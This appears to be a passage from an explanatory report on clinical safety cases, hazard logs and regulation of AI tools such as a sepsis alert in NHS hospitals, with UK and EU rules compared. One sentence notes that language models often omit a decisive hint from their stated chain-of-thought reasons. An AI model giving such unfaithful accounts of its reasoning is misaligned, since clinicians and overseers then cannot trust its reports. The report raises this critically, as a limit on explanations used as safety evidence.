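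Small hospitals could measure a tool's performance more precisely by pooling their cases. Ten hospitals that pooled a year of cases would have 200. If the tool found 170 of them, the 95% interval for the share it finds would run from 79% to 89%, compared with 64% to 95% for one hospital alone. The hospitals could also share a definition of sepsis, the analysis software, and a set of cases for testing each update. Buying and testing together would add work, though. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports that networks of NHS hospitals that jointly chose AI for chest scans had to put considerable time and effort into involving local organisations.

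A pooled result can also hide poor performance at one hospital. The tool might find 88% of cases at nine of the hospitals and 60% at the tenth, and the average would still be 85%. Each hospital would therefore have to check its own data feed, count its alerts and look up its missed cases. The tenth hospital would read 20 records a year and find that the tool had missed about eight cases, rather than the three expected from the average.

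## How is the evidence turned into a safety claim that someone answers for?

A reviewer at the tenth hospital who finds that the sepsis tool missed eight of 20 patients still needs to know whether that is bad enough to switch it off, and who may decide. Industries such as aviation, railways and nuclear power try to settle such questions in advance with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Hospitals in England are expected to have one for software that affects patients' care.

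### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is small enough for evidence to support. "The alert is safe" is too vague to test. "Version 3 of the alert is acceptably safe as an extra prompt to look for sepsis on this hospital's adult wards" is better because it clearly excludes the children's ward and version 4. The *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) of ELFT, an NHS trust in east London, likewise ties the claim to a given application and environment at a defined point in the system's life.

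The word "acceptably" requires a judgement. Every sepsis alert misses some patients, so the hospital has to decide how much risk the benefits are worth and write down its reasons.

The hazard log, the working record behind the safety argument, lists each way the system could harm a patient, what could cause that harm, what controls the hospital has in place, and how much risk remains. Hospitals usually rate the severity and likelihood of the harm on five-point scales. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to track each hazard in the log from detection through mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or dates so that a reader can trace the changes.

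Some causes have nothing to do with the model. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) mentions an error in the codes that fed patients' records into QRISK2, a British calculator of heart disease risk. Clinicians had to review patients who had been given wrong scores over seven years. QRISK2's formula is published, but reading it could not have revealed the error.

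### A hazard log entry for the invented alert

The most serious hazard of the invented sepsis alert is that a patient with sepsis gets a low score and staff delay treatment because of it. In the hospital's records, the alert missed 15 of 100 septic patients, and 9 of those 15 had no lactate result. Suppose a year-long silent trial gave the same figures, and doctors, who could not see the scores, promptly treated 4 of the 6 missed patients who had a lactate result.

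| Cause | Control | Evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lactate result has not arrived | The screen shows "No result: call a doctor" instead of a low score | The audit of missed cases, and a check of the display with dummy patients | Whether nurses do call a doctor |
| The model underrates a patient whose data are complete | Doctors treat suspected sepsis whatever the score | Prompt treatment of 4 out of 6 such patients in the silent trial | Whether doctors do the same when they can see a low score |
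| Laboratory data stop reaching the software | The software shuts down and warns staff | A test in which IT staff cut the connection | Whether it notices a partial failure |
| The tool becomes less accurate | Staff review all 25 or so sepsis cases each quarter and investigate if the tool missed eight | A calculation that this would catch a fall in sensitivity to 60% in 85% of quarters | Smaller falls, which could go unnoticed for most of a year |

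The entry also needs a named owner. This might be the medical director, who would accept the remaining risk after a clinician trained in software safety has reviewed the evidence. The owner should have the authority to turn the alert off, since otherwise she would be answering for something she cannot control.

Finally, the entry lists the events that reopen it. These might include eight missed cases in a quarter, serious harm to any patient after a low score, a vendor update, a new laboratory analyser, or a request to use the alert on another ward. Without such a list, the safety case would still describe the tool as it was when the medical director signed.

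Opacity makes the second row of the table much harder to write. If the score were interpretable, the team might split "the model underrates a patient" into specific causes, such as counting a missing test as normal, and fix each one. With an opaque model, the team can find some of these causes by auditing errors, but has to group the rest under one heading. The control for that group can only act after the model has made its mistake, and here it is a doctor's judgement.

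### "A clinician reviews the output"

In a safety case, review by a clinician is a fairly demanding claim, not an established fact about how the hospital works. The clinician must see the output in time, have information that does not come from the tool, recognise the error, and have the time and authority to act on it. A training record shows only that someone has told her to do this. The biased model in the JAMA experiment misled clinicians who were reviewing its output, which is a reason to want better evidence than a training record.

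In the invented example, the remaining risk depends almost entirely on this claim. If doctors ignore low scores, they will still treat four of the six patients promptly, and the other two will wait as they would have without the tool. If every low score causes a delay, all six will wait, and the tool will have delayed treatment for four patients a year.

The hospital could test the claim by comparing doctors' behaviour before and after they can see the scores. But a fall from 4 of 6 patients to 2 of 6 could easily be chance. If ten similar hospitals pooled their cases, a fall from 40 of 60 to 20 of 60 would be hard to attribute to chance. Until such figures exist, the medical director should assume that the tool may delay treatment for up to four patients a year, and ask whether faster treatment for other patients justifies that risk.

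The claim is easier to support where a trial has tested the tool and its users together. In MASAI, the interval cancer results reflected any errors radiologists made in accepting or rejecting the software's marks. A Swedish clinic using the same version in the same way could cite the trial as evidence that review works well enough, but not if it replaced its radiologists with less experienced readers.

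### England's standards for makers and hospitals

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Each requires a process for managing risk, a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 case for all its customers, but every hospital has to write its own DCB0160 case because the same software can be dangerous in one hospital and harmless in another.

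This gives a hospital some protection against secrecy. According to NHS guidance, the manufacturer must share its DCB0129 safety case report with a hospital that deploys the product. It need not share its risk management file under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, but it must state the device's remaining risks in the instructions, manual or label. The NHS also tells adopters in its guidance not to adopt technology that fails the clinical safety standards.

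The current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Oskrochi and colleagues call both standards legal requirements, but NHS England says health bodies need only "have regard to" them, which generally means they need a good reason to depart from them. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stricter duty to comply, including for IT suppliers, and NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

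It also accepts that the current versions do not deal adequately with AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 identified important gaps, including AI governance, and participants wanted stronger monitoring after installation. They still preferred modernising the standards to replacing them. NHS England's public consultation asks whether the guidance on applying the standards should extend to AI, whether the rules should be lighter for lower-risk products, and whether the clinical safety officer's role needs a clearer definition.

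More immediately, many hospitals do not appear to follow the standards. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Those that replied with figures reported 14,747 uses of digital tools, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among the tools with data on safety cases, 17.3% had reports under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Only 13 organisations had both reports for every tool.

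These figures cover all digital tools, so they do not show how often AI tools lack a safety case. A missing report doesn't prove that a tool is unsafe, or that nobody assessed it. But the figures could also understate the problem. Three trusts said they used only three digital tools in the whole organisation, which is hard to believe, and a hospital that has overlooked a tool is unlikely to have a safety case for it.

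Workload may explain part of the problem. The median trust reported 49 tools. If a safety officer needed two weeks to write the safety case for each tool, she would take almost two years to finish, and by then many of the tools would have changed.

### What if nobody can explain the model?

BS/AAMI 34971, a guide published by British and American standards bodies in 2023, shows manufacturers how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It includes users' excessive trust in a device among the risks to manage. Under the guide, if a model cannot be fully explained, the manufacturer should justify that and reduce the resulting risks.

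This is a sensible demand because it makes the manufacturer defend the model's opacity. For the invented alert, the vendor might show that its opaque model finds 85 of 100 septic patients, while the best interpretable score finds 75 with the same number of false alarms. It would then have to describe the controls that make up for the loss of understanding, such as local tests and an audit of missed cases. If the interpretable score found 84, the vendor's justification would be much weaker.

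In MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the UK government accepted a related recommendation that manufacturers should say how far users can interpret and question the basis of a device's outputs. A plain statement that users cannot do so would stop a hospital from listing "the doctor checks the tool's reasoning" as a control in its hazard log.

### Five checkpoints for explanations

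*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, November 2025) goes further and proposes making explanations a regular part of the evidence. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, would add five checkpoints to the existing NHS process without creating new documents. The last column of the table gives an assessment based on the studies of SHAP, LIME and heat maps discussed earlier.

| Checkpoint | Explanations to record | What they could support |
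|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Feature scores averaged over many patients | A suspicion about what the model relies on, which someone can then test |
| Validating the model | SHAP or LIME for individual patients | Very little, because a wrong result can have a plausible explanation |
| Clinical evaluation | Heat maps and written reasons, reviewed by clinicians | That clinicians can read the display, but not that they will notice errors |
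| Controlling risks | A summary of these findings in the safety case | No more than the findings themselves support |
| Monitoring | Changes in the explanations over time | A reason to check accuracy |

Nobody had tested the proposal in a working NHS service when Gigiu published it, and its worked example is a simulation. In the example, a sepsis model gives a lot of weight to age and white blood cell count but little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records this as a hazard because the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers add data and retrain the model. SHAP then shows a better balance between the inputs and, according to Gigiu, LIME confirms that individual predictions fit expected physiology.

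The first half of the example is persuasive, because low weight on lactate is a good reason to check how the model treats patients with high lactate and otherwise mild symptoms. But the second half treats a better explanation as evidence of a better model, without evidence that the retrained model missed fewer cases. A developer could easily produce a chart that doctors like without making patients any safer, much as the insulin team's penalties changed the explanations but not the dosing network.

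The monitoring checkpoint has a different weakness. Arun and colleagues found that retraining the same network could change its heat maps considerably, so a change in explanations may not mean a change in accuracy. Conversely, if a new laboratory analyser reads every lactate slightly low, the alert may miss more patients while the ranking of its inputs stays the same. Explanations might sometimes give an early warning, but the hospital would still need to count missed cases.

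For language models, Gigiu suggests recording summaries of the chain of thought and displays of which words received the most attention inside the model. These are even weaker evidence of why the model gave an answer, since models often omit a decisive hint from their stated reasons. Gigiu's other suggestions, such as recording every version, instruction and safety setting, are more useful because a hospital can verify them.

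Gigiu acknowledges that SHAP and LIME can be unstable and says that explanations should complement tests of performance, bias and safety, but elsewhere calls them core safety evidence, which is too strong. Gigiu also recommends starting with lower-risk software and includes triage tools in that group, even though a triage tool could send a septic patient to the back of the queue.

The paper argues for change partly on the grounds that AI gives varying results where older software always gives the same one. Language models often do vary, but a fixed sepsis model returns the same score every time it receives the same data, so repeating the test would reveal nothing. Testing such a model is difficult because no specification defines the right score, and developers can find out what it is only by comparing many scores with what happened to the patients.

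### When a safety case confirms what its authors believe

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. Nimrods had been in service for more than 30 years, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for them only the year before the fire.

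The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire, and that a competent one would have found them. The safety case was full of errors, and BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards open without making that clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long, and that this assumption turned the work into a paper exercise.

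The engineer Nancy Leveson has made the general objection that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. A hospital that has already paid for a sepsis tool would be tempted to do the same. Its safety case could be long, orderly and signed by the right people, yet add little to the information in the vendor's brochure.

In its consultation, NHS England asks how hospitals should deal with old systems that never met the standards. One of the possible answers is to allow a "proven in-use" justification that reduces the requirements, which could easily bring back the assumption behind the Nimrod case. Years of use can be good evidence of safety if the hospital has looked for failures, but much weaker evidence if it has only waited for complaints.

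Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that two practices make a bad one less likely. The first is independent challenge, in which someone with no stake in the tool tries to show that the claim is false. For the invented alert, that person might ask to review every death from sepsis in which the last score was low. The second is to record evidence against the claim beside the evidence for it. The log would have to include the facts that the tool missed 9 of 10 patients without a lactate result and that other hospitals had found more false alarms than the vendor reported. Anyone who dismissed these facts would have to write down why.

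Neither practice is foolproof. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. A hospital's challenger needs access to the raw records, enough time to read them and a way to stop the launch. Even then, a hazard nobody has imagined will not be in the log. Little direct evidence shows that hospitals with safety cases harm fewer patients than those without. The best argument for writing a safety case is only that it gives critics a specific claim to attack and a named person to take their criticisms to.

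### Who would answer under the UK proposals?

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. A year later, the Commission made 44 recommendations. The best-known, described in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), is to authorise new AI models in stages, much as learner drivers start with L-plates. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully once it had proved safe in real use. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's working life, a public source of safety information about individual devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

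Staged authorisation would supply evidence from ordinary use that tests on stored cases don't provide, but its value will depend on what a model must do to pass each stage. A single hospital sees too few cases of sepsis to measure an alert's sensitivity quickly, so the early stages would need several hospitals or a long time. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the first users could be health care providers that have shown they are ready for AI. This would protect patients during the early stages, but a model that does well in the best-prepared hospitals may do worse in others.

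The Commission also proposes to divide responsibility among manufacturers, health care providers, clinicians and regulators. Patient Safety Learning reports a strong consensus in the Commission's earlier call for evidence that accountability should not rest with one person or institution. That is fair to the junior doctor, who cannot be expected to make up for a missing validation study. But shared responsibility could leave each party assuming that another has checked the tool.

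The Commission's main answer to this is contracts. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes a recommendation that contracts between manufacturers and health care providers state clearly who must deliver each risk control. For the invented alert, a contract could require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of an update and the hospital to count missed cases every quarter. Someone would then be responsible for each control in the hazard log. Another recommendation would let the regulator agree in advance to certain kinds of update, within set limits, as the FDA already does.

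HTN also reports that many AI products reach the market as Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, on the manufacturer's own declaration. The Commission thinks some of them may need more oversight. It would allow fines for manufacturers that break the rules and improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA.

On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out its first priorities in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but this did not change the law. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), lists ten areas for work over the next year, including stronger checks after sale and a culture of reporting. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare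 recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA also invited applications for a third phase of its AI Airlock, which will focus on monitoring devices in use. That phase might be a good place to test whether changes in explanations give any warning of falling accuracy.

A health bill could eventually make the MHRA more directly answerable. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the bill contains a power to create a licensing system for devices, under which the MHRA might assess them itself instead of relying on outside bodies. Later regulations would supply the details.

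### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU has put more of these duties into law. Its AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that helps diagnose or treat patients. The manufacturer must give users instructions that state the device's accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable risks. It must also design the device so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

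A hospital that uses such a device has its own duties as a "deployer". It must follow the instructions, make sure any input data it controls are suitable, and keep the device's automatic records for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the device presents a risk, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use.

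The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone this to 2 August 2028. The boundaries are also not entirely clear, and Arnold & Porter report that the trade association MedTech Europe has warned of legal uncertainty over devices that combine fixed rules with AI.

| | Manufacturer answers for | Hospital answers for | Position in December 2026 |
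|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Risks of the product | Risks of using it in that hospital | Health bodies must have regard to them |
| National Commission | Reporting falling performance, and its share of the controls | Readiness, staff training, and its share of the controls | Government has accepted the proposals, but they are not law |
| EU AI Act | Instructions, and a design that people can oversee | Competent overseers, monitoring, and suspending use | Not yet applicable to medical devices |

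The EU duties do not require a hospital to write a safety case, and a hospital could satisfy the rule on oversight by naming a trained doctor without measuring whether she catches errors. DCB0160 comes closer to requiring that evidence, because it makes the hospital assess its own use of the product. But breaches of the EU rules will carry penalties, whereas England has no central system for checking whether hospitals comply with DCB0160.

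### Governance inside the hospital

At East London NHS Foundation Trust (ELFT), a board that must include the clinical safety officer reviews each system's configuration, deployment, safety case report, hazard log and safety events. This is a good arrangement for an AI tool because the people who approve an update also see the incidents. ELFT wrote its policy for clinical software in general, so a board reviewing AI tools would also need someone who could tell whether a validation study included enough cases.

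The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on AI in September 2025. It recommends a formal governance structure, local testing, continued monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary and includes no recommendation to combine the results into a single argument that an AI tool is safe.

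Incident reports should reopen a safety case between scheduled reviews. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* tells general practices to log safety incidents and report them to the manufacturer, to the body that commissioned the service, and nationally through the Learn from Patient Safety Events service. Reporting incidents externally matters because ten hospitals might each dismiss one odd failure, while the manufacturer would see a pattern.

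If the junior doctor's patient became seriously ill, the manufacturer would learn very little from a form that recorded only a delayed blood test. A useful report would also give the software version, the score of 12 and when she saw it, which results were missing then, and whether the score influenced her. For this, the hospital needs to have stored the score when it was shown, because the software will have recalculated it within minutes. The doctor must also be willing to admit that she relied on it, which is more likely if the hazard log already lists false reassurance as a risk of the tool.
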